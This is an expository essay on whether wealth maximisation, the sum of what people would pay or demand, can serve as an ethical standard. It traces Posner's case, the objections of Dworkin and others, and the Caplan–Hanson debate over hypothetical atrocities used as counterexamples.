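# Can the sum of what people would pay serve as an ethical standard?

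## What does it mean to judge by what people would pay?

Wealth maximisation is a standard for judging acts, legal rules and policies by the total value of their results. Value is measured in money, as the amount each person would pay to get a result or would demand to put up with it. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, proposed it as an ethical principle in a 1979 article and again in his book *The Economics of Justice* (1981). Cost-benefit analysis, which many governments use to assess roads, safety rules and pollution limits, relies on much the same arithmetic, though most economists who practise it claim less for it than Posner did.

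One long-running objection is that the sum of what people would pay includes cruel and exploitative wants along with all the others. The dispute depends on a few terms from economics, several of which mean something else in ordinary speech.

### Preferences, pleasure and welfare

A preference is a particular person's comparison between things, as when Anna prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how this idea became central to economics. Earlier economists largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, so preferring X to Y meant getting more pleasure from X. In the early twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should settle for knowing which of two things a person ranks higher. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed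 defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind, but most economists have not gone that far.

Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, describes preferences in the economist's sense as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are total because they take in everything that matters to the person. In ordinary speech, a man may prefer to stay in bed and yet get up, out of duty, to help a friend move house. An economist would say that he prefers to help, because his ranking already includes comfort, friendship, duty and, if he has them, envy and spite.

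Preference satisfaction means that what a person prefers comes about, whether or not the person enjoys it or learns of it. If a woman in Oslo wants a certain forest in Borneo to survive and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she never hears of the forest again. If loggers clear it and a friend tells her it survived, she is pleased, but her preference is not satisfied. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also counts a preference as satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs, even if no feeling accompanies it.

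Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, is a separate matter. Some philosophers think it consists in mental states such as happiness, others in goods such as health and friendship, whatever the person thinks of them, and others in preference satisfaction itself. The last view has difficulty with preferences based on mistakes. Leiter Reports (2004), a philosophy blog, gives the case of Richard, who wants Mexican food, goes to a neighbourhood dive, eats salsa full of salmonella and dies two days later. He got the meal he preferred, but it did not make his life go better. Fumagalli replies to such cases by counting only informed preferences, those a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement.

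In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that preferences are evidence of welfare, but that satisfying them is not what welfare consists in. This evidence is reliable when people are pursuing their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Both conditions can fail. People also act on their concern for strangers, traditions and justice, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems impossible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. Inferring preferences from what people would pay ties them to choice, so the resulting figures include spending that does not benefit the spender.

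### Offers and demands

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up in money to get something, and it cannot exceed what the person has or can borrow. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take in money to part with something already held, and it may have no upper limit. In symbols, let V(m, with) stand for how highly someone ranks having m dollars together with the thing in question, and V(m, without) for having m dollars and lacking it. For a person with m dollars, willingness to pay (P) and willingness to accept (A) are the sums that make these equations true:

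V(m − P, with) = V(m, without)

V(m + A, without) = V(m, with)

Each equation gives the price at which the person is indifferent between trading and not trading. The person would buy at any price below P and sell at any price above A.

The two sums can differ greatly. A woman with $4,000 and no credit can offer at most $4,000 for an operation that saves her sight. If she could already see well, she might refuse $4 million to go blind. The sums differ partly because her money limits what she can offer, and partly because someone who already has a valuable thing is in effect richer than someone who has yet to buy it. *New Compensating and Equivalent Variation Closed-form Solutions for Non-Separable Public Goods* (2024) derives formulas in which a larger income raises willingness to pay, all else equal. Psychology also contributes to the difference. The American economist Richard Thaler described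 an "endowment effect", in which people inflate the value of what they already own. *Two-Price Equilibrium* (2021) represents this effect by adding a bonus to the ordinary value of each item a person owns.

It is unclear how much of the measured gap between what people would pay and what they would accept is real. In experiments and surveys, the gap tends to be wider for public goods, such as clean air, than for ordinary private ones. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, which uses wetland conservation in northern Quebec as its case, argues that the design of past experiments may explain part of the gap, including methods that gave people no good reason to answer truthfully. It also notes that researchers mostly ask what people would pay, even where existing rights make it more appropriate to ask what they would accept.

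Who holds a right can change which outcome has the greater value, because people may demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Imagine a resident who would pay $200 for quiet nights but would demand $900 to give them up, and a factory owner who would gain $500 from running machines at night. If the owner has the right to make noise, the resident's $200 is less than the owner's $500, so noise has the greater value. If the resident has the right to quiet, the $900 she would demand is more than $500, so quiet has the greater value. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so someone has to settle who holds the right before anyone can add up the sums.

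### The house and the car

In an example Posner gave in 1985, the owner of a house will not sell for less than $100,000, and the best offer is $90,000. The surplus from a sale is the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept, which here is minus $10,000. The house is worth more to its owner than to anyone else, so by this standard the owner should keep it. An official who forced the sale would reduce total value by $10,000, whatever price he set. "Wealth" in Posner's sense therefore differs from market value. The house counts as $100,000 of wealth because its owner would demand that much, even though no buyer would pay it.

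In the other example, a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $5,000 to its owner, so a sale creates a surplus of $5,000. At a price of $7,000, the buyer gains $3,000 and the seller $2,000. At $9,500, the buyer gains $500 and the seller $4,500. At any price p, the buyer gains 10,000 − p and the seller gains p − 5,000, which add up to $5,000. The size of the surplus therefore depends only on what the car is worth to each of them, and the price determines how they split it.

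### Two tests for a change

Selling the car at any price between $5,000 and $10,000 leaves both people better off. If the sale harms nobody else, it is a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off, by their own preferences. Few people object to such changes, but public decisions are rarely Pareto improvements because they usually leave someone worse off, such as a homeowner who loses a garden to a new road or a firm that loses money because of a new rule.

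In 1939 the British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do so. The economist Steven Landsburg gives an example in *Efficiency Experts*, a post on his blog The Big Questions. Bill Gates lives next door to you and likes loud music at night. The music is worth $10,000 to him, and your sleep is worth $25 to you. Suppose nights are quiet now and the town is deciding whether to permit the music.

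If Gates pays you $5,000, he comes out $5,000 ahead and you come out $4,975 ahead, so the change is a Pareto improvement. If the town permits the music and he pays nothing, he is $10,000 ahead and you have lost $25 worth of sleep. The change still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because he could have paid you and kept most of his gain, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because you are worse off. The net gain is $9,975 either way, so no one could tell from that figure alone whether he paid you.

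Landsburg uses the figure to show how much room there is for a better arrangement, but he doesn't think it settles what to do. He says he has never heard of an economist who thinks every efficient policy is good. Uwe Reinhardt, a Princeton economist whose criticisms had prompted the post, replied in the comments that he did not object to the exercise when the compensation is actually paid, but he doubted that many public policies work that way.

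The test can also contradict itself by ranking A above B and B above A. Hammond (1982) recalls in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, a review of Posner's book, that economists have known this since 1941. The contradiction can arise when a change is large enough to alter prices, because the new prices make some people richer and others poorer, which changes what they would pay. Posner thought the problem exaggerated. Hammond thinks the reliable cure is to measure every offer from one fixed starting point, but he considers this impractical because after many changes nobody will remember what people would have paid at the start.

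### The standard as a formula

With these terms in hand, the standard is short enough to write on one line. For each possible outcome x, add up what it is worth in money to every person affected:

W(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x)

Here v₁(x) is the value of the outcome to the first person, compared with how things stand now, and so on up to the last person. For someone who gains, this value is the most they would pay to have the outcome. For someone who loses, it is minus the least they would accept to put up with it. The best act or rule is the one with the largest W. Hammond writes that the procedure "amounts to adding dollars".

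The formula does not include people's reasons for wanting an outcome. Suppose a town is considering cutting down an old hedge. One resident would pay $500 to have it removed because it keeps the sun out of her kitchen. Another would pay $500 because he hates the man who planted it and would enjoy his distress. Each offer adds 500 to W. The planter's loss is also counted, at whatever he would demand in compensation, but the analyst has no way to record that one of the offers came from malice. This follows from the economist's idea of preference as a ranking that reflects everything a person cares about, including the person's hatreds.

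### Real sales, imagined sales and utilities

People arguing about the standard often conflate a completed purchase, an imagined purchase, and a sum of utilities. When the buyer in Posner's example pays $7,000 for the car, both parties show that they prefer to trade. An onlooker can tell from the sale alone that the car is worth at least $7,000 to the buyer and at most $7,000 to the seller.

A judge or an analyst often has no such sale to observe. He may reason that the buyer *would have* paid more than the owner *would have* asked, and award the car to the buyer. If the buyer pays nothing, W still rises by $5,000, since it does not depend on the price, but the former owner has lost a car worth $5,000 to her without agreeing to it. The estimate may also be wrong. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, a meta-analysis, finds that hypothetical figures are on average 21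 per cent higher than what people really pay. Better methods might remove that error, but the owner still would not have agreed. A defence of the standard that appeals to free exchange therefore applies directly to completed sales, but needs a further argument to cover imagined ones.

The sum of what people would pay is different from a sum of utilities. Utility here is how much an outcome matters to a person, on a scale common to everybody. Adding utilities requires interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. We cannot make that judgement just from what each person would pay. For a small change, that amount is roughly the utility the change brings divided by the utility of one more dollar. Suppose a concert would bring a rich person and a poor person ten units of utility each. If an extra dollar is worth a tenth of a unit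 to the rich person and a whole unit to the poor person, the rich person would pay $100 and the poor person $10. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) models this difficulty with a planner who observes what each buyer would pay, but not how much of it comes from taste and how much from income. The dollar total equals a sum of utilities, up to a change of unit, only if an extra dollar brings everyone the same utility.

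A person may be willing and able to pay for someone else to suffer, and this standard counts that desire like any other. Can people who judge by the total keep such desires from deciding the outcome without adding a separate moral principle?

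## Why would anyone treat it as an ethical standard?

Posner set out his case in *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979). He argued mainly against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, added up over everyone. He thought that a sum of wealth gave ethics a firmer basis than a sum of happiness. He also thought that economics was distinct from utilitarianism, though many people regarded it as utilitarianism applied to markets.

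### What wealth has over happiness

Posner begins by arguing that what people would pay is easier to measure than happiness. Nobody can measure happiness in common units, so a judge who tries to maximise it has to guess how much each side would suffer, and he may favour the side he likes. Market prices give him better evidence of money values. If smoke from a factory takes $300,000 off the price of nearby houses and a filter costs $80,000, he can order the filter without knowing how much any resident minds the smoke. The advantage is smaller where no market exists, as with a lost limb or a ruined view, because the judge has to guess the sum. Even then, other people can check his guess against what people pay in similar cases.

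Posner also argued that a society that pursues wealth rewards people for producing what others value. In a market, most people can spend only after they have supplied something others want, such as labour, goods or the use of land. Even a wholly selfish person therefore has to benefit others, and usually cannot keep the whole benefit for himself. When the owner in Posner's example sells her car for $7,000, the buyer gains $3,000. A penniless thief may want the car just as badly. A utilitarian has to count the thief's pleasure, but Posner does not have to count the thief's desire, because the thief cannot pay for the car. Posner thought that ordinary virtues such as honesty and promise-keeping also follow from the standard, because they make trade cheaper.

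Having money is only loosely linked to having produced something, because people also inherit money, win it or extract it through a monopoly. Posner also accepted the harsher consequence that someone who cannot earn enough to live on, perhaps because of a disability from birth, has no say in how a society uses its resources unless a person with money cares about them. Many people would count this against the standard, since the person who cannot earn enough has done nothing wrong.

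One argument for the standard is that it protects people's choices. If a homeowner refuses $90,000 for her house, her refusal is decisive under Posner's standard, and no official may override it on the ground that the bidder would be happier there. Posner applied the same reasoning to basic rights, arguing that the law should give each right to whoever is likely to value it most. People generally value their own labour more than strangers do. If the law gave one person's labour to another at random, the first person would usually buy it back, so it saves trouble to let people own their labour from the start.

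The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) that it is circular to decide who should own what by asking what people would pay, because what they can pay depends on what they already own. A woman who owns her labour may refuse any offer for it, but if someone else owns it, she may be too poor to buy it back. The calculation can therefore support either her freedom or her servitude, depending on which it starts from.

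### Agreeing in advance

Respect for choice covers the homeowner well, but most legal rules leave somebody with a loss he did not choose. Posner addressed this problem in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication* (1980), arguing that people can consent to a loss before they know whether they will suffer it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to losing, so long as nobody cheated or forced him. A business owner who loses customers to a better product is in a similar position, because the profits of running a business include something extra for that risk. Economists call this advance payment for a possible loss *ex ante* compensation.

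Posner's main example is the law of car accidents. Under strict liability, a driver who injures someone pays for the harm no matter how carefully he drove. Under negligence, he pays only if he was careless, so someone injured by a careful driver bears her own loss. Posner wanted to show that even she can be said to have agreed to the negligence rule.

Suppose that everybody drives, and that all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident and to suffer one. Each can buy liability insurance, which pays the people he injures, and accident insurance, which pays for his own injuries. The yearly premiums here are invented for illustration:

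| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | $600 | $200 |
| Accident insurance | $0 | $300 |
| Total per driver | $600 | $500 |

Under strict liability, a driver who hits someone always pays, so drivers don't need to insure against being hit. Under negligence they do need that insurance, but the combined cost in this example is lower, perhaps because a victim can claim from her own insurer without suing anyone. Before any accident happens, every driver would choose negligence, because it saves each of them $100.

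Now suppose a careful driver hits Carla and breaks her leg. Under the rule, he owes her nothing. If she bought accident insurance, her insurer pays. If she did not, she kept the $300 and took a chance, like the person with the lottery ticket. On Posner's account, the lower premiums had already compensated her for the risk, and she would have agreed to the rule if asked. Every driver would have chosen this rule, and it also wastes less money, so wealth maximisation appears to have everyone's consent.

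The philosopher John Rawls had used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents or social position. Posner objected to going that far. The drivers in his example know who they are and what they can earn, and just don't know which of them will crash.

However, people know who they are, so some will have reason to refuse. Suppose one of Carla's neighbours never drives. She pays no liability premium under either rule, so the cheaper premiums don't help her. Under strict liability, any driver who hits her has to pay. Under negligence, she must spend about $300 on accident insurance or bear the risk herself. In a group of nine drivers and one pedestrian, negligence saves the drivers $900 in total and costs her $300. Total wealth is $600 higher, but she would still vote against negligence.

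Posner did not think that a rule needed unanimous support, since almost no rule could get it. He applied the argument mainly to judge-made law on accidents, contracts and property. Over a lifetime most people are on both sides of such rules, and a judge who tries to use them to help one group often fails. If courts make landlords responsible for more repairs, for example, landlords can raise the rent. The argument from advance agreement is therefore strongest for rules whose losses fall more or less at random, and it gives little support to a rule whose losers could have known at the outset that they would lose.

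### Consent that nobody gave

In *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980), the philosopher Jules Coleman objected that Posner had confused consenting to something with being compensated for it and with having good reason to agree to it. Someone who buys a cheap house in an area with many burglaries is compensated for the risk by the low price, but she has not consented to a burglary. Similarly, Carla had good reason to prefer the negligence rule, but she never agreed to it. Even real consent can be troubling when it comes from desperate poverty.

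Dworkin had made a related point in 1973, writing about Rawls. Suppose a man does not know what his painting is worth on Monday and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday, since he never actually agreed.

Posner accepted that nobody asks drivers to approve the law of negligence. He compared his method to what a judge does when a contract doesn't cover some event, such as a warehouse fire. The judge works out what the two sides would have agreed to if they had thought of it, and few people regard this as an abuse. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the judge is completing an agreement that the two sides made, while Carla and the driver who hit her had never met and had no agreement to complete.

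Part of the argument still holds. If a rule improved everyone's prospects, including Carla's, she has less to complain about than if it had sacrificed her for others from the start. But then the rule is justified because it improved her prospects, and her supposed consent adds nothing. This justification doesn't apply to the pedestrian, because the rule made her prospects worse.

### Is wealth worth having for itself?

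Dworkin's larger objection in *Is Wealth a Value?* was that a gain in wealth, as Posner defines it, may not be an improvement of any kind. In his example, Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, without payment, at less expense than haggling would have involved. Social wealth has risen by $1. Dworkin denied that this made the society better in any way, even a small way that the injustice to Derek might outweigh.

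In another version, Derek is poor, sick and miserable, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and contented, and would pay $3 for it because he might read it one day. The transfer still adds $1 to social wealth, even though it makes Derek much worse off and Amartya hardly better off. Dworkin concluded that wealth loses its appeal as a goal once it no longer goes along with happiness.

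Someone who favours the standard can use an example with a larger difference in price. If Amartya would pay $3,000 for the book and Derek would take $2 for it, many people would think that Amartya ought to have it, and that a society which regularly moved things to people who would pay far more for them would be doing something right. But the price difference matters to them partly because it suggests a large difference in how much the book would improve each man's life. If they learn that Amartya is a billionaire who bids $3,000 for anything he likes, the gain is still $2,998 but seems to matter much less.

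Posner replied mainly by pointing to what wealth is good for. He described his standard as a blend of two traditions. Money buys much of what makes people happy, so the standard gives weight to happiness, though less than utilitarians do. It also gives weight to consent, since most wealth comes from voluntary trade, though less than the philosopher Immanuel Kant might have wanted.

The legal scholar Anthony Kronman attacked this combination in *Wealth Maximization as a Normative Principle* (1980). Utilitarians and people who care about consent can usually both approve of a voluntary sale without Posner's standard. The standard adds something only when it recommends taking a thing from one person and giving it to another who would have paid more. The loser has not consented, and total happiness may have fallen, as it does in Dworkin's second story, so neither tradition supports the combination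 in those cases. Kronman also thought the standard favoured people who were already well off, since they can offer more for whatever a court has to award. The economists Glick and Lozada have since made this complaint about every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics. They argue that each one favours wealthy people or firms, either because it depends on who owned what beforehand or because it gives a large advantage to those who have political influence or can afford to go to court quickly.

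Posner also argued that a society would serve utilitarians' own ends better by pursuing wealth than by pursuing happiness. Officials who tried to maximise happiness would have to compare feelings they cannot observe. They would also need the power to move money and people around according to their guesses, and people who expected to lose their earnings this way would have less reason to work. A society that protected property, enforced contracts and let people trade would probably grow richer, and its members could use their wealth to pursue whatever made them happy.

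Dworkin had anticipated this kind of argument, which he called a false-target argument. An archer whose arrows drift to the left may hit the bullseye more often by aiming to the right of it, and a society that cares about happiness might likewise do best by aiming at wealth. This position is respectable, but it depends on evidence about how closely wealth and happiness go together, and on showing that no other target would do better. One alternative could be to aim at wealth and also provide medicine for people in Derek's position. A utilitarian who accepts Posner's advice also has no reason to follow it when wealth plainly rises and happiness plainly falls. For the utilitarian, wealth is then a useful guide to happiness, which is a more modest role than Posner first gave it.

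### Efficiency as an adviser's tool

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defends much the same calculation but doesn't claim that it is an ethical standard. In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls it a serious confusion to think that efficiency should be morality. He regards efficiency as a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want. In his view, it produces moral outcomes only when the people involved want to be moral.

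Hanson had explained the tool in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, which he posted on 14 April 2009, the day he debated his colleague Bryan Caplan. People in conflict can fight, do nothing or make a deal, and they often cannot tell how they would fare under a particular deal. Hanson thinks neutral experts can help if they have a reputation for suggesting deals from which most or all parties can expect to gain. Such an expert adds up what a deal is worth in money to each person, much as Posner would, and recommends it if the total is positive. Where cash payments are cheap to arrange, the expert also recommends that the winners pay the losers.

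Some deals will still leave people worse off, either because payments are impractical or because the adviser has made mistakes. Hanson's answer is a "meta-deal", in which people adopt efficient deals consistently across many topics. Suppose a woman faces a long series of decisions, each with a 50 per cent chance of gaining her $30 and a 50 per cent chance of costing her $20, for an average gain of $5. After 100 such decisions, her expected gain is $500, and the chance that she has lost overall is only about 2 per cent. Hanson uses this effect, the law of large numbers, to argue that mistakes matter less as the meta-deal covers more topics.

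It works only if the same people do not keep losing. A man who loses $20 in each of the 100 decisions ends up $2,000 poorer, and more decisions would make him worse off. Hanson allows for an exception of this kind, but it seems too narrow. He says that if economists made fair and consistent estimates, a person could expect to lose from the meta-deal only by having private information that he was hurt more than they thought, in topic after topic. But a poor man's offers are small because he has little money, and everybody can know that. If a town repeatedly chooses between a road that he wants and one that richer residents want, he may lose every time even if the estimates are accurate. Cash payments could make up for this, but Hanson recommends them only where they are cheap.

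Hanson worries more about biased advisers. He admits that partisan influences are common in economics, often because its leading figures share the same sympathies. He thinks simple models, standard statistical methods and peer review help, but he trusts economists' advice most when they agree with each other and the topic is far from politics.

### What an adviser can and cannot conclude

If the calculation is only a tool for advisers, a positive total shows that a deal may be available, not that anyone ought to do anything. The people concerned still have to accept the deal. Hanson recognised this in the comments on a post by Caplan, where he discussed a choice between helping 90 per cent of people and helping 10 per cent. He thought it obvious that he should help the 90 per cent. But if the existing arrangement favoured the 10 per cent, and changing it needed more than 90 per cent agreement,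 he would sadly set the better option aside as not feasible.

The adviser also accepts people's wants as they are. In the *Efficient Economist's Pledge* (2009), posted two days after the debate, Hanson promised to do this and not to preach to clients unless asked (Caplan quotes the passage in *The Pledge for Efficiency versus the Attack on Signaling*). He also said that he need not accept every client. An economist could therefore refuse to help a cruel client without changing the method, but would have to find the reason for refusing outside it.

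An efficiency calculation can make arguments about policy more honest. In The Big Questions post, Landsburg imagines an economist leading a politician to admit that his proposal aims to transfer resources to sick poor people. The economist says that is fine, and that they can now debate whether to do it. The calculation doesn't settle that debate, but it exposes a goal the politician had concealed behind another one.

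A deal that benefits everyone can still be a poor one, depending on what would happen without it. Hanson compares deals with fighting, among other alternatives. If a strong man would otherwise fight a weak man and take all his savings, both may prefer a deal in which the weak man hands over half. The weak man does better than he would have in a fight, but he has still lost half his savings to a threat. An adviser who looks only for mutual gains from that starting point has no grounds to object to the deal.

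The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that satisfying preferences cannot be all that matters, because justice and beauty matter too, and because people's preferences are sometimes spiteful or confused. Hanson replied in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* that anyone whose moral choices are consistent can be described as having moral preferences, and that those preferences contain all the moral values the person acts on. People who disagree about morality can then make deals. For example, an opponent of whaling and an opponent of gambling might each support the other's campaign. This answers the objection that preferences must be selfish, but it does not show that a person's moral preferences are correct, or that adding up what each side would pay is the right way to settle a moral disagreement.

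### Who loses from efficiency?

Caplan, who is also an economist at George Mason, disputed the idea that everyone gains in the long run. He wrote on Econlib (2009), an economics website, that "everyone" includes people with very unusual preferences. Kim Jong-Il, then the dictator of North Korea, had power over a nation, and billions in compensation could not have bought him the same life. An elderly misanthrope with no children may die before the gains reach him. Caplan guessed that at least 10 per cent of people would lose if a society always followed efficiency.

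Hanson answered in the comments that one should ask people early in life, before they know how things will turn out. He suggested asking whether Kim, at fifteen, could have been confident enough of his future to reject the rule whatever the compensation. He estimated that under 1 per cent of people, judging at about age ten, could reasonably expect to lose, provided that the rule compensated for a few obvious factors. Neither man offered data for his figure. Even 1 per cent of the world's population at the time was more than 60 million people, and Hanson's estimate is not a reason for those people to accept the rule.

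Caplan put the point more sharply on Econlib (2010). He wrote that efficiency helps the people who want the efficient outcome, and that it would be equally true to call it a tool for hurting everyone else. Hanson replied that knowing where to find something always helps both those who like it and those who want to destroy it, and repeated his argument that gains and losses tend to cancel out over many decisions. Caplan answered that they cancel out for some people and not for others, and that it was convenient to ignore the others. Caplan seems right about this. Hanson's reasoning supports the claim that most people can expect to gain, which is a good recommendation for an adviser, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone can.

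Hanson has often called his view "dealism", and in 2012 Caplan criticised it under that name in another Econlib post, first as impractical. He said that nobody had adopted any of Hanson's unconventional policy deals, and that people often get what they want more easily by persuading, moralising, tricking or bullying than by making deals. The Pope would baffle Catholics if he tried to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he tells them that it is wrong. Someone who bumps into an angry drunk in a bar does better to apologise than to offer him money. Hanson could accept most of this, since people can ignore good advice, and an adviser can recommend an apology instead of a payment.

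Caplan also charged that dealism is itself a moral view. He suspected that Hanson thinks it right to keep agreements and wrong to fight someone who has offered a reasonable deal. Some of Hanson's words support Caplan. In his post from the day of the debate, Hanson calls the role of the neutral arbiter noble. He also says he will give people what they want because that is what he would want an adviser to do for him, which is close to the Golden Rule. An adviser can have moral reasons for taking up his work and still keep them out of his calculations, just as a doctor may treat patients out of compassion but rely on anatomy to set their bones. But Hanson does need a moral reason to serve all parties fairly when one would pay him more to cheat.

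Much of the disagreement between the two men is about method. In *Pre-Debate Disagreement*, Caplan argued that moral philosophy should start from simple, concrete cases and build cautiously, and he thought it "ridiculously easy" to find cases in which the efficient act was wrong. In *The Common Sense Case for Liberty*, he opened his side of the debate with the example of a genocide that enough people would pay to bring about.

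## Which monstrous transactions does it seem to approve?

Caplan and Hanson debated at George Mason University on 14 April 2009. In his opening statement, Caplan described two imaginary cases in which an atrocity has a positive total.

In one of them, six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 to make the Holocaust happen, and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it. The surplus is $5.4 trillion:

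(6 trillion × $1) − (6 million × $100,000) = $6 trillion − $600 billion = $5.4 trillion

Each Nazi would pay only about the price of a chocolate bar, while each victim would pay a hundred thousand times as much to stop them. The total favors the Nazis only because there are a million of them for every victim.

In Caplan's other example, the only people in the world are a millionaire named Hannibal, a slave trader, and 10,000 penniless orphans whom the trader owns. Hannibal wants to eat the orphans, and the trader has no use for them but likes money. The orphans can offer nothing, so their wish to live adds nothing to the sum of what people would pay. If Hannibal spent his whole million, he would pay $100 for each child, and no one else could offer anything.

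The economist David Friedman, commenting on Caplan's blog the next day, pointed out that the cannibal example depends on inequality. A dollar matters far less to Hannibal than to an orphan, so the purchase can raise the dollar total while greatly reducing happiness. A utilitarian can therefore condemn it. The Nazi example is harder for utilitarians, because the mild pleasure of a large enough crowd might also outweigh the victims' suffering. Caplan answered that Hanson defends efficiency as an alternative to utilitarianism, so the conclusion about Hannibal still follows from Hanson's view.

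Both examples also depend on who holds which rights at the start. Caplan asks what the Jews would pay to prevent the killing, but Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post, measures a loss by the compensation the loser would need. Most people would not accept any sum in exchange for their lives, so if the calculation starts from a world in which the victims are safe, a single refusal would make the total negative. When commenters raised this point, Caplan replied that Hanson lets the analysis start from any status quo, including one in which the victims have already lost their right to live. The orphans start without that right. A defender could insist that everyone starts out owning their own body, but would have to justify this without appealing to what people would pay, to avoid the circularity Dworkin described.

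### What Hanson accepted

During the debate, Caplan said that Hanson had recently told him "the main problem" with the Holocaust was a shortage of Nazis. He also said that Hanson would call Hannibal's purchase the "optimal outcome". The next day, in a post titled *Are Grotesque Hypotheticals Cheap Shots?*, Caplan wrote that Hanson had accepted both conclusions when pressed and had mainly objected that such cases have little to do with real policy. But an audience member commented that people he had talked to thought Hanson had deflected the examples.

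Hanson committed himself to part of this in a post before the debate, where he said that a deal is good if the sum of its dollar values is positive, and bad otherwise. If we accept Caplan's figures and starting point, the Holocaust counts as a good deal in that sense. Three days after the debate, Hanson commented under Caplan's post that his position had been misrepresented. He said he endorses efficiency as part of his meta-deal covering many decisions, and does not claim that it matches moral intuitions or raises total utility in each case.

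This reply does not help with massacres, because the people killed cannot gain from later decisions. Another commenter, Wei Dai, noted that the economist Ian Little had disputed a similar long-run argument in 1950.

The two men were also partly arguing about different questions. Hanson had described the topic in *Caplan-Hanson Debate Tuesday* as how far economists should promote liberty or efficiency, while Caplan treated it as a question about which acts are right.

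Other writers then misreported the exchange. In *Haunted By the Hitler Hypothetical*, Caplan says a blogger called Faith Heuristic wrote that the "Law and Economics crowd" would accept slavery and genocide. The economist Brad DeLong quoted the passage but replaced "they" with "libertarians" in brackets. Caplan complained that this made him appear to hold the view he had attacked. He added that everyone who judges acts only by their consequences must endorse something monstrous in some imaginary case. If so, the Nazi example counts against many theories besides Hanson's. The cannibal example is a more specific objection, because it depends on measuring people's interests in money.

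### What Posner conceded

Posner offered wealth maximisation as an ethical standard, but later admitted that it had troubling results. In 1985 he conceded that it does not condemn slavery in every case, and that it is an incomplete guide to what we ought to do. He went further in his 1995 book *Overcoming Law*. *Overcoming Posner*, a review of the book by the legal scholar Gerard Bradley (1996), quotes him as listing "torture and gruesome punishments, enforcing contracts of self-enslavement, permitting gladiatorial contests" among the implications of typical economic thinking.

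Each of these could pass. A criminal considers both the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment, so a government could save money by hiring fewer police and torturing the few criminals they catch. In Bradley's example, mutilating a handful of criminals a year would probably deter crime more cheaply than imprisoning thousands. In a contract of self-enslavement, a man might sell the rest of his working life for a sum that his family needs now. Gladiators might agree to fight for high pay, which the promoter would recover from ticket sales.

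Bradley complains that Posner never calls these results immoral, and that Posner says only that they do not correspond to our intuitions. This concedes less than it first appears to, because someone can admit that a theory conflicts with our intuitions without saying which he would give up.

### Three sorts of case

These examples raise different moral questions, so an answer to one may not work for another. In the Holocaust, the sale of the orphans and judicial torture, other people harm victims who have not agreed to it. The victims' refusal affects the total only by the amount of money attached to it, which is zero for the orphans.

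The gladiator and the man who sells himself do agree to their bargains. A defender can say that each preferred the bargain to the alternatives, and that a ban would take away an option he wanted. The objector then has to explain what is wrong with a bargain that both sides chose, perhaps by pointing to the poverty that made it attractive or to the buyer's reasons for wanting it.

In other cases, the only gain is that people are no longer offended. According to Bradley, Posner notes that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to lock up beggars because the sight of them distressed passers-by. Posner admits that such distress could also justify discrimination against minorities on economic grounds, which would make economics "a potential menace to basic liberties".

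His main illustration is a law against homosexual acts. Suppose a million people would each pay $20 a year for such a law because they hate the thought of what their neighbours do, and it would take $1,500 a year to compensate each of the 10,000 people it would restrict. The law's annual benefits are $20 million and its costs are $15 million, so it passes the test. Nobody in the majority needs to meet the people restricted or know who they are. As in the Nazi example, many weak preferences outweigh a few strong ones.

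### The argument and its logic

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. If the total of what people would pay and demand settles which act is right, then in any situation the right act is the one with the largest total.
2. In Caplan's imaginary situation, killing six million people has the largest total.
3. In that situation, killing them would be wrong.
4. Therefore, the total does not settle which act is right.

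Caplan cites a passage from the philosopher Michael Huemer to answer people who find it odd that an imaginary case could refute a theory about the real world. Huemer argues that if a theory implies an act would be right in a situation where it would surely be wrong, the theory is false, even if that situation never arises.

A commenter called Philo objected to the logic. In elementary logic, "if B, then C" counts as true whenever B is false. Since six trillion Nazis do not exist, "if they existed, the killing would be right" and "if they existed, the killing would be wrong" would both count as true, and nothing would follow from them. Caplan replied that he had left out a passage in which Huemer dealt with this. The usual remedy is to read each statement as a claim about what would be right if the situation arose. The two statements then contradict each other as long as the situation is possible,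 and a world with six trillion Nazis is possible, though improbable.

A defender of the standard therefore has to reject one of the premises or explain why we should not trust our judgement about the third.

### Accepting the conclusion

One could consistently deny that the killing would be wrong, but that would undermine the case for the standard. Posner recommended wealth maximisation partly because it supports ordinary virtues and rights. If agreement with ordinary moral judgement counts in favour of the standard, disagreement about genocide must count against it.

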